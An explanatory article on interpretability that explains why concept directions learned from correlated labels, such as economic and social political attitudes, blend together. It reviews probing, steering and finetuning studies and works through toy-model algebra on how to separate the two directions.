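# Confounded concept directions in language models: why correlated labels such as economic and social attitudes come out as one direction, and how to separate them

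## What is a concept direction, and when is it confounded?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it predicts the next word. Researchers often search those numbers for a *concept direction*, which represents one concept, such as truthfulness or political leaning. Texts further along the direction have more of the concept. Researchers learn the direction from labelled examples, but one example can carry several concepts. For instance, the statement "The government should tax the rich to pay for pensions, and schools should teach traditional religious values" is left-wing on economics and conservative on social issues. A single "left–right" direction gives it only one number. Whether that number should be left, right or near zero depends on which of the two attitudes the direction is meant to measure, and even once a researcher has decided that, the number may blend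 both.

The same difficulty arises with real parties. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes learning separate directions for four political dimensions. It gives the example of France's National Front, which is popularly seen as far right but supports left-leaning economic policies. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) calls the concept a researcher wants to measure the *target*, and a distinct attribute that may go along with it a *nuisance*. In a study of economic attitudes, social attitude is the nuisance, and in a study of social attitudes the roles are reversed.

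### Activations, layers and directions

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, which Hu and colleagues write, in simplified form, as:

h(next layer) = h + attention(h) + feed-forward(h + attention(h))

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token's list by itself. The list h at a given layer is the *activation*. It has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Each activation is therefore a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A sentence produces one activation per token at each layer, and researchers have to choose which to keep.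 Hu and colleagues use the last token, Tsatsos averages the last eight, and Klein averages over the whole text. Layer choice also matters because Hu and colleagues found that left-wing and right-wing economic statements almost overlap in the early layers and separate clearly only after the middle ones.

The step from points to directions assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The standard illustration comes from earlier word models. In some of them, the list for "king" minus the list for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so the difference can serve as a gender direction. An activation can lie far along many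 directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of one that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

How well the assumption holds depends partly on how strongly it is stated. The claim that *all* features are directions has known counterexamples, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this strong claim "almost certainly false" for these models, while accepting that directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful. Days of the week are the best-known exception. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them arranged in a circle, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, later showed that they behave like seven separate states around that circle, with little meaning in between. Even where there is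 curved structure, a model can still use linear directions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a Qwen model compared numbers using linear directions, although the numbers also lay on a curve.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues list liberal versus conservative perspective among the features with evidence for a linear representation. But they stress that such a claim is meaningful only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test data. For example, linear classifiers trained on the activations of a small Othello-playing model could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The model had a clean direction for a concept slightly different from the one the researchers first named, and "left-wing" may well be a similarly inexact label.

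### Three ways to learn a direction

Suppose a researcher has a set of statements labelled left or right, and has recorded one activation for each at a chosen layer. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other, the *difference of means*:

u = (average h of the left statements) − (average h of the right statements)

Hu and colleagues call this CAA, after contrastive activation addition, the technique that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. In the original version, the two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". The vector is the average difference in activations within pairs. Panickssery and colleagues argue that holding the rest of the prompt constant cancels out confounding variables. This removes whatever the two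 prompts share, but if the economically left answer is also the socially liberal one in most pairs, both attitudes remain in the vector.

A *probe* approaches the task as prediction. Logistic regression, the usual choice, looks for weights w and an offset b such that

P(left | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes as close as possible to the true labels. Here w·h is the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, and then take w as the concept direction. Since the objective rewards correct labels and nothing else, the probe will use any part of the activation that helps it predict them, whether or not that part has to do with economics.

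The remaining method also starts from pairs, with one left and one right statement on the same topic. For pair i it takes the difference dᵢ = hᵢ(left) − hᵢ(right), and then finds the direction of length one along which these differences spread out the most:

u = the unit vector that maximises the variance of u·dᵢ

This is the *first principal component*. Some papers call the method RepE, after *Representation Engineering* (2023), which flips the sign of every other difference when it extracts processes such as lying. Without the flip, the shift that all the pairs share would be lost, because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average. This method relies less on labels than the other two, so it finds whatever varies most between the paired statements, which may or may not be the labelled concept.

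*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these techniques and several others on sets of 500 concepts, and found difference of means among the best for recognising a concept in text. But none of the three formulas includes the social label. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) traces the trouble with correlated concepts to this practice of fitting each direction without information about the other concepts in the data.

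### Detection, steering and two measures

Researchers use a finished direction u either to read activations or to change them. Reading, or *detection*, means computing the score s = h·u. This score can be misleading if u blends two concepts. In a toy model with two-number activations, the first number rises with economic leftness and the second with social leftness, and the opening statement has the activation (2, −2). A purely economic direction, (1, 0), gives it a score of 2, which is clearly left, but a blended direction, (1, 1), gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the statement looks centrist. Both directions give a positive score to a statement that is left on both counts, such as (2, 2), so a test set made up of such statements would not reveal the difference.

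*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. It divides their dot product by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1 / (1 × 1.41), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. The cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

A common measure of how well a score detects a concept is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three left statements score 5, 3 and 1, and two right statements score 2 and 0. The left statement scores higher in five of the six left–right pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A score with a perfect AUROC can still depend on something other than the concept, as Klein shows with a small example. Suppose a score is 1 for economically left statements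 and 0 for economically right ones, plus half a point if the statement is socially left. The economically left statements then score 1 or 1.5 and the economically right ones 0 or 0.5. Every economically left statement still ranks above every economically right one, so AUROC is still 1, even though the score also changes with the social attitude.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to h while the model runs, replacing h with h + αu. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy barely changed the same model's multiple-choice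 answers, and large multipliers degraded the text the model wrote.

A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily steer the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a linear classifier can decode a feature from whether the model uses that feature to produce its output, and only an intervention gives evidence about the model's use of it. *Representation Engineering* likewise warns that a direction that works for reading may fail to control anything.

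### Confounded directions and entangled concepts

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. Erogullari and colleagues found that directions learned separately for correlated features like these come out similar, and that when they steered an image generator towards "necktie", it could add a moustache as well. A direction like this is *confounded*, meaning that it also carries a second feature because the two labels went together in the training examples. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that, in an audit, a concept the network never used can look important merely because it accompanies one the network did use.

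*Entangled concepts* are a different matter. Their directions overlap in the model itself, or changing one changes the other, however carefully the researcher chose the examples. (Usage varies here; Erogullari and colleagues write "entangled" for the necktie case.) A simple model makes the difference visible. Let T be 1 or 0 for the target and N likewise for the nuisance, and let each activation be

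h = Tu + Nv + noise

where u and v are the true directions of the two concepts, each of length one. Suppose a researcher recovers u perfectly. The score is then

h·u = T + N cos(u, v) + noise

If u and v are perpendicular, the nuisance drops out. If they overlap, even the exact direction of the target responds to it.

Klein simulated this model in 256 dimensions, varying the two causes separately, and measured how far the score moved when only N flipped, as a fraction of the score gap between the two target classes. When the true directions were perpendicular, this fraction was about 0 if the labels agreed in half of the training examples and about 0.75 if they agreed in 90% of them, so confounding can occur without entanglement. When the labels agreed only half the time, the fraction still grew by 0.83 to 0.87 as the true directions moved closer together, and AUROC fell by at most 0.03 for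 the ordinary methods. Klein offers the simulation as an illustration, not as a model of real activations, but overlap also occurs in real text. In restaurant reviews, the direction for service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with a direction for food learned while opinion of the service stayed fixed.

The remedy depends on whether the overlap comes from the data or from the model. A researcher who suspects a confounded direction can add *mixed cases*, examples on which the two labels disagree, such as the statement about pensions and religious teaching. With enough of them, social attitude no longer predicts the economic label, which removes the confound from the data. Mixed cases cannot separate concepts that the model itself encodes along overlapping directions, because even perfectly balanced examples would only give a more accurate estimate of those directions. The researcher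 then has to read the activations differently, change the intervention, or accept and report that the two concepts move together.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to active safety monitoring, so confounding now matters in practice: a monitor built on a confounded direction may react to the wrong attribute. To detect harmful requests, Tsatsos trained probes on a prompt set whose safe half deliberately includes alarming words, as in a question about how to "kill" a Python process. On prompts from another source, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm.

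Steering can change more than the researcher intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Each steered behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The best variant of cosine similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects, so two behaviours can move together even when their vectors are nearly perpendicular. Political output can also shift when steering targets something else. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered models to reduce hallucination, and the models' agreement with political statements shifted by between 25% towards the right and 28% towards the left, depending on the model. They make no claim about the mechanism. Some of the shift may come from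 confounded vectors, and some from concepts that the models themselves associate.

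## Do economic and social attitudes go together, in people and in language models?

Wanting higher taxes on the rich does not logically commit anyone to a view on abortion or immigration, so whether economic and social attitudes go together is an empirical question. Among the general public in most countries, left-wing economic views are nearly unrelated to left-wing social views or slightly negatively correlated with them. The two tend to go together among politicians in many countries, and to some extent among politically engaged citizens of rich countries. In this respect, language models resemble politicians more than the general public.

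### What surveys find

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, used World Values Survey answers from about 326,000 people in 99 countries from 1989 to 2014. They had three measures of cultural (here, social) conservatism: views on abortion and homosexuality, on immigration, and on women's role in the workforce. Their two economic measures covered social welfare and private versus government ownership of business. For each of the six pairs of one cultural and one economic measure, the average correlation within countries was small and negative. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7% to 21% of countries and significantly negative in 34% to 58%. Adjusting for age, sex, education and income left the pooled relationships near zero or slightly negative.

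These measures are crude. The two questions behind the social welfare score had an average correlation of only 0.22 with each other, so the true relationships may be stronger than the reported ones. But random noise in the answers weakens a correlation without reversing its sign, so it is a poor explanation for the many negative results.

Malka and colleagues suggest that many people want both cultural and economic protection. Someone who values security and certainty may want traditional norms to protect the culture and an active government to protect incomes, which puts that person on the right socially and on the left economically. Consistent with this, people in their data with a stronger need for security were further right on social questions and further left on economic ones, as were people with less education or income.

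The correlation varies widely between countries. In formerly communist countries, it was significantly negative in 52% to 84% of cases, depending on the pair, and significantly positive in at most 7%. Elsewhere it was positive in 10% to 28% of countries and negative in 23% to 46%. It also varied with political engagement. It was flat or slightly positive among highly engaged people in developed or socially liberal countries, and slightly negative for almost everyone else.

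In the United States, social and economic conservatism usually correlate positively, and more strongly than they did some decades ago, but Malka and colleagues note that the correlation holds mainly among people who follow politics closely. Political scientists usually explain it by saying that parties combine positions to build coalitions, and attentive voters learn which positions go together. Western European parties have tended to combine free-market economics with traditional values, or redistribution with progressive values. Few parties there are both economically left and socially conservative, although voters with those views are common.

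More recent work supports this. *Left-Right Identities and Political Preferences*, an online analysis of survey data, reports that in most countries people's left–right identity correlated only very weakly with their actual preferences. The few exceptions, including the United States, were all Western, rich and democratic. The analysis explains this by arguing that beliefs are more structured where party systems follow clear ideological lines. Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025), in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, asked people in ten Western democracies open-ended questions about the economic and cultural divides. People closely linked the two, but even in these countries different groups gave them different meanings.

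The sign of a correlation can depend on whether the same answers are compared between countries or within them. *Why Do Prosocial People Dislike Markets in Some Countries* (Czeglédi, 2026) compared support for private ownership with trust in other people and with "postmaterialism", roughly the priority people give to self-expression over material security. Neither measures social liberalism, but the statistical point applies to it too. Countries with more trusting or postmaterialist populations also had more support for private ownership on average. Within individual countries, the correlations were scattered around zero and often negative.

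The correlation therefore depends on the population, not on the meaning of the words. Suppose a researcher collects statements from politicians, and the economic and social labels agree in 90% of them, so r = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If the statements instead come from a public in which the labels agree 45% of the time, r is −0.1. "The government should own the railways" is equally left-wing in both collections, but it predicts social liberalism in the first and, very weakly, social conservatism in the second. A label that seems to be a good stand-in for both attitudes in the United States could therefore mislead in Poland. People who write at length about politics are probably more engaged than average, so the text that language models learn from may well show a stronger correlation than exists among the public.

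### One number per politician

The best-known political directions in language models come from US politicians, the population in which economic and social attitudes are most closely correlated. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians, covering everyone who served in the 2019–2021 Congress, plus the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and began the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompts mentioned no policy and differed only in the name.

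They labeled each politician with a DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure in political science. Its creators fit a statistical model to how each lawmaker voted on each bill, and the model places lawmakers who vote alike close together. The method produces more than one dimension, but Kim and colleagues used only the first, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

They then fitted probes to the model's attention heads. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own shorter list of numbers x. Llama 2 has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, which gives 1,024 probes. Since the label y is a number and not a yes or no, each probe used ridge regression, choosing weights θ to minimise

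Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where the second term is the usual penalty on large weights. Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. For the best head in each model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.85 to 0.86. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised it to between 0.86 and 0.89. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better in any consistent way, which supports the idea that the models represent this score linearly.

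When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to write in the voice of news outlets, the probes trained only on politicians also ranked the outlets' political slant, with a correlation of about 0.80. Steering the selected heads made the models' text more liberal or more conservative.

This is good evidence for a liberal–conservative direction, which is all that Kim and colleagues set out to find. It does not tell us whether the direction is economic, social or both. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is an equal blend of an economic position E and a social position S:

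y = 0.5E + 0.5S

A politician with E = 0.8 and S = 0 gets a score of 0.4, and so does one with E = 0.4 and S = 0.4. Because both have the same label, training does not teach the probe to distinguish them. E and S are even harder to separate if nearly every politician has E close to S, because a probe that reads only E, only S or any mixture of the two will predict y about equally well. The news outlets' slant scores don't help separate E from S, since they are also single left–right numbers.

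Party membership alone could explain much of the probes' accuracy. If two parties were the same size and their scores did not overlap, a probe that recognised each politician's party but ordered the members within each party at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. The actual results are higher, so the probes must also capture some differences within parties, but 0.85 is less impressive than it first looks. With separate economic and social labels, such as those in the four-dimension dataset of Hu and colleagues, researchers can at least test which attitude a direction follows.

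### Finetuning on economics alone

Single left–right labels could produce a confounded direction even in a model that keeps economic and social attitudes separate. A better test of whether the model links them is to change its economic views without giving it any social content, and then see whether its answers on other subjects change.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, did this by finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (training it a little further on a small set of examples). A Claude model wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours low rates and taxes on consumption, the left-leaning answer favours progressive taxes on capital and wealth, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All the answers are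 in dry academic prose. The instructions to Claude excluded parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and the researchers reviewed every answer.

They finetuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked all three copies about ten subjects that the training examples did not cover. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the change in the average score from the original model, so negative numbers are shifts to the right.

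| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
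| Education philosophy | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The average shift was −0.20 after right-leaning training and +0.20 after left-leaning training. Everyday preferences, such as food and daily habits, mostly moved in the same directions, but less. On questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05. Judges from three other model families largely agreed on which subjects moved and in which direction, but agreed less on how far. The trained models scored within one percentage point of the original on a school mathematics test, so the training had not simply damaged them.

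But the judge's scale has the same weakness as a single voting score. Under its instructions, support for free markets and support for tradition both count as signs of a right-leaning answer. If a finetuned model argued for market solutions to pollution, its score would move to the right even if its social attitudes had not changed.

Graham and colleagues also gave the models the Political Compass Test, which is more informative here because it scores the two attitudes separately. It has 62 statements and two scales from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean economically left on one scale and socially libertarian on the other.

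| Training data | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic style | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational style | +1.38 | −5.95 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic style | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics, academic style | −3.50 | −5.74 |

Right-leaning economics raised the social score as well as the economic one, but by much less. In the academic style, the economic score rose by 4.4 points and the social score by 1.5. In the conversational style, they rose by 9.8 and 2.2. On this test the two attitudes are only loosely linked, and a model can end up slightly right of centre on economics while staying firmly libertarian on social questions.

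The balanced model moved further to the right than the academic right-leaning model on both scales, so the academic right-leaning model's movement on this questionnaire may not come from its right-leaning content. Comparing the left-leaning and balanced models isolates the effect of economic stance better, because both learned from the same questions, answered in the same style. They ended 6.5 points apart on economics and 3.8 points apart on social attitudes. These gaps must come from the difference in economic stance or from chance variation between training runs.

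Training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, and Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the model's starting point. That starting point was somewhat left of neutral, at about 0.58 on the judge's scale averaged over the ten subjects, so training on even-handed answers may have brought the model closer to the middle. Style also seems to matter, since the average shift was −0.05 with academic answers, −0.02 when the same content was conversational, and −0.01 with balanced answers to practical business questions. The average effects on the ten subjects are −0.15 for right-leaning training and +0.25 for left-leaning training when measured against the academic balanced model instead of the original.

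The same control weakens the replication on Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google. Its average shifts were −0.04 for right-leaning economics, +0.09 for left-leaning economics and −0.06 for balanced economics. The left-leaning result is still clear, but the right-leaning model moved no further right than the balanced one.

Graham and colleagues also ran a test without a judge, in which GPT-4.1 had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the left-leaning model 86%, the balanced model 59% and the right-leaning model 42%. These figures average over both orders of presentation, because order affected the results. The right-leaning model's majority choice changed on 40% of the questions when the order changed, and an earlier version of the test that always listed the right-leaning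 answer first had overstated that model's shift.

### Examples in the prompt and a test with music

Prompting might produce much of this effect without any training. To check, Graham and colleagues put five of the economics questions and answers in the original GPT-4.1's prompt (few-shot prompting) and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. On new economics questions, this worked almost as well as finetuning, with right-leaning examples producing a shift of −0.21, compared with −0.26 for the finetuned model. On the ten other subjects, right-leaning examples had little effect, with shifts between −0.08 and +0.07, while left-leaning examples produced shifts of +0.13 to +0.19, closer to the finetuned model's +0.17 to +0.25.

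Graham and colleagues see few-shot prompting as a way to predict, with little compute, which direction finetuning will push a model. It predicted poorly for right-leaning economics. Its success with left-leaning examples may be partly an effect of prompting itself, because examples of snobbish answers about classical music, which have no obvious left-wing content, also moved the model left, by as much as 0.19 on some subjects. The safer conclusion is that finetuning spreads an economic stance further than a handful of examples does.

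Consistent reasoning could explain some of the spread from economic to social attitudes. An economist who thinks people respond strongly to incentives might apply the same reasoning to crime or schools and reach conservative conclusions. But Graham and colleagues also found a spread when they replaced economics with music. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that favoured country music and traditional songs, with no policy content, and its Political Compass scores went from −8.4 to +3.4 on economics and from −8.1 to +6.1 on social attitudes. Consistent reasoning cannot explain this shift, because no argument leads from country music to lower taxes. More likely, the model associates a certain kind of person with this musical taste and with conservative economic and social views. Graham and colleagues suggest that finetuned models infer an identity from the examples and apply it elsewhere,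 but they leave open whether a single internal feature is responsible.

When they mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the left-leaning model's average shift fell by half, to +0.10, and the right-leaning model's fell to −0.02. They chose the subjects by hand, so they could have missed changes on other subjects, and they tested only ordinary supervised finetuning on models without extended reasoning. They also found a similar effect with human-written questions and answers from think tanks, but those texts were openly political and some covered the same subjects as the test.

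### Prompts aimed at a single axis

The coupling could in principle be a by-product of finetuning, which changes a model's weights. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with instructions alone. The study tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 70 political questions ten times under each of 12 personas and ten times without a persona, for a total of 63,700 answers. The personas were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version. A separate scale measured views on progress versus tradition.

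The models followed the personas readily. Differences between personas explained about 88% of the variation on the economic scale and 93% on the progress–tradition scale, while differences between models explained less than 3% of either. But a persona meant to shift answers on one scale also shifted them on the others. Answers clustered around left-wing economics with progressive values and right-wing economics with traditional values. Few answers combined left-wing economics with traditional values or right-wing economics with progressive ones, and in smaller pilot tests the models drifted towards the common combinations even when the prompt explicitly asked for a mixed position.

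The pattern is particularly clear in two of the models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6. The economically left persona was meant to have no social position, but when it went from its stronger to its extreme version, the models' answers on progress and tradition kept moving, while their economic answers became slightly less left-wing.

Some of this coupling may come from the prompts. The extreme authoritarian persona, for example, describes human nature as "sinful", a word with a religious and traditional flavour, so a shift towards tradition is to be expected. The study also tested the models only in English and made them pick one of five answers to each question. Six of the seven models began on the economic left and the progressive side, so they had more room to move under a right-wing persona. None of this easily explains why the models so often failed to take a mixed position when asked for one directly.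 Because of that failure, a researcher who wants to use a model to write mixed cases needs to check whether the statements actually have the intended labels.

### Neurons that several topics share

Neither of these studies looked inside a model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, did, in four Llama and Qwen models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on left-leaning and on right-leaning answers about one of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. They then ran the left and right versions on the same text and measured how much each neuron, a single unit in the feed-forward blocks, differed between them. For one topic, the score of a neuron was

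S = √(average over tokens of (a_right − a_left)²)

where a is the neuron's activation in each version. With the threshold they settled on, about 5% of neurons counted as political for a given topic. Neurons that passed the threshold for all six topics were "general political neurons", and the rest were specific to a topic. The general group made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific group about 0.65%. In other words, nearly nine out of ten neurons that mattered for one topic mattered for all the others too.

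Zhang and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the answers by copying their activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original while it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right across the topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly changed answers on their own topic, with small changes elsewhere.

They then tried to prevent the spread by freezing the general neurons during finetuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, finetuning on right-leaning economic answers with no neurons frozen produced a drift of 0.68 on the other topics, by their error measure. The drift was 0.44 with the general neurons frozen and 0.72 with an equal number of random neurons frozen. Averaged over the six topics, freezing the general neurons reduced the drift from 0.63 to 0.42. These neurons therefore account for some of the coupling, but about two-thirds of the drift remained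 when they were frozen. Freezing them reduced the drift a lot after training on crime but hardly at all after training on science.

The shared neurons may not be specifically political. Zhang and colleagues selected neurons that differed between left-leaning and right-leaning versions on every topic, but the versions may also differ in tone. In their sample data on racial bias in the justice system, the left-leaning answer asserts that unfairness exists, while the right-leaning one urges caution and case-by-case judgment. A neuron that responds to assertiveness could therefore meet the selection criterion on all six topics.

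The experiments suggest that the coupling comes at least partly from the model itself, not only from badly chosen labels. The economics answers that Graham and colleagues used had no social labels, so correlated labels in that training set cannot explain why the left-leaning and balanced models differed on social questions. GPT-4.1 must have linked economic and social attitudes before the finetuning, most likely because they go together in the text it originally learned from. Better-labelled examples may not remove a link that is already in the model. A model may also represent the two attitudes separately and only tend to shift them together when it writes. Well-chosen examples could then yield a direction that measures economic attitudes accurately, even though steering along it still changes what the model writes about social issues.

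## Why do correlated labels produce a shared direction?

In a real network, nobody knows the true directions for economic and social attitudes, so it is hard to tell where a blended direction came from. The simple model of target and nuisance from the first section can serve as a toy model here, because it fixes the true directions in advance. T is now 1 for an economically left statement and 0 for an economically right one, and N is 1 or 0 for a socially left or right one, with half of the statements on each side. The activation is

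x = Tu + Nv + noise

where u and v are perpendicular and have length one. The noise stands for everything else about a statement, such as its topic and length. It has the same variance σ² in every direction and does not depend on the labels. This imaginary network keeps the two attitudes completely separate, so any blending must come from the examples or the learning method.

### Averages carry the second concept along

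Suppose the two labels agree in 70% of the statements. Then 70% of the economically left statements are also socially left, compared with 30% of the economically right ones. The noise averages out, which leaves a mean activation of u + 0.7v for the economically left statements and 0.3v for the economically right ones. The difference of means is u + 0.4v, and 0.4 is exactly the label correlation r. The same steps for the social label give v + 0.4u. For any r, the two learned directions are

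economic: u + rv, social: v + ru

Their dot product is 2r and each has a squared length of 1 + r², so

cosine similarity = 2r / (1 + r²)

At 70% agreement, the cosine similarity is 0.8 / 1.16, or 0.69. At 90% agreement, r is 0.8 and the cosine similarity is 1.6 / 1.64, or 0.98. The cosine similarity is higher than r because both vectors rotate towards each other. At r = 0.8, each has turned by 39 degrees, so two directions that were perpendicular are now only 13 degrees apart. More examples with the same correlation do not help, since they only make the averages more precise estimates of the blended directions.

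A statement that is only socially left scores 0.8 along u + 0.8v, almost as high as a statement that is only economically left, which scores 1.

The same algebra may explain why Erogullari and colleagues found similar directions in celebrity photographs. Their standard method predicts activations from labels instead of labels from activations. For yes/no labels, this gives the same direction as the difference of means.

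### Why a regression probe can do better

A probe that predicts the label by linear regression can avoid most of this blending if the noise is low. Among statements with the same economic label, activations vary along u only because of noise, so the variance there is σ². Along v they vary more, because some of these statements are socially left and others socially right. This adds (1 − r²)/4 to the variance. In the toy model, linear regression in effect takes the difference of means, u + rv, and divides each part by the variance in its direction. The weight on v relative to the weight on u is then

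4σ²r / ((1 − r²) + 4σ²)

The table gives this ratio for two noise levels. The standard deviation of the noise is one tenth of the gap between left and right at σ² = 0.01, and half the gap at σ² = 0.25.

| Labels agree | r | Weight on v: difference of means | Weight on v: regression, σ² = 0.01 | Weight on v: regression, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
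| 90% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When there is little noise, the economic part of the activation is enough to predict the economic label, and the social part adds almost nothing. The social part becomes useful when there is a lot of noise. If the two labels agree 90% of the time, social attitude alone predicts the economic label with 90% accuracy, so a probe trained only to predict that label does better by using it. As the noise grows, the ratio approaches r and the probe's advantage over the difference of means disappears.

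Marks and Tegmark discuss the same correction for variance in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a paper on finding a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They note that the correction amounts to the classical method of linear discriminant analysis, and they prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data and an equal spread within the two classes. The toy model's statements form four clusters instead of two even clouds, so logistic regression would not give exactly the numbers in the table, but the pattern is the same.

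Even when noise is low, the probe can lose its advantage if the penalty on large weights is very strong. Such a penalty keeps all the weights close to zero, and the probe's direction then approaches the difference of means, which contains the full share of v.

The choice of examples near the boundary can also produce a shared direction. When a line can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty gradually approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can use a second concept it does not need if that concept also separates the classes among the examples closest to the boundary.

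In a simple example with four statements, each activation consists of an economic number and a social number, where positive means left-wing. The two economically left statements are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the two economically right ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The economic number alone classifies all four correctly, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. An equal blend of the two numbers also classifies all four correctly, but the nearest examples are 1.41 away, so the maximum-margin classifier is the equal blend. This happens even though the economic and social labels agree in only half of the statements, which makes their correlation r equal to 0. The blend has the larger margin because both statements with weak economic content have matching social content. A researcher who balances only the overall counts would not notice this.

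### What the first principal component finds

Methods that start from pairs can also blend the concepts. If one statement in each pair is both economically and socially left and the other is both economically and socially right, every difference within a pair is the economic direction u plus the social direction v, plus noise. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that the mean of the differences recovers a constant shift exactly. Here that shift is u + v, so the mean is an equal blend whose cosine similarity to the true economic direction is only 0.71.

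The first principal component is the same blend if the researcher first subtracts each pair's midpoint, an option in the steering software *EasySteer* (2025). The two statements in a pair then lie at plus and minus (u + v)/2, so the activations vary most along u + v. Flipping the sign of every other difference, as in *Representation Engineering*, has the same effect.

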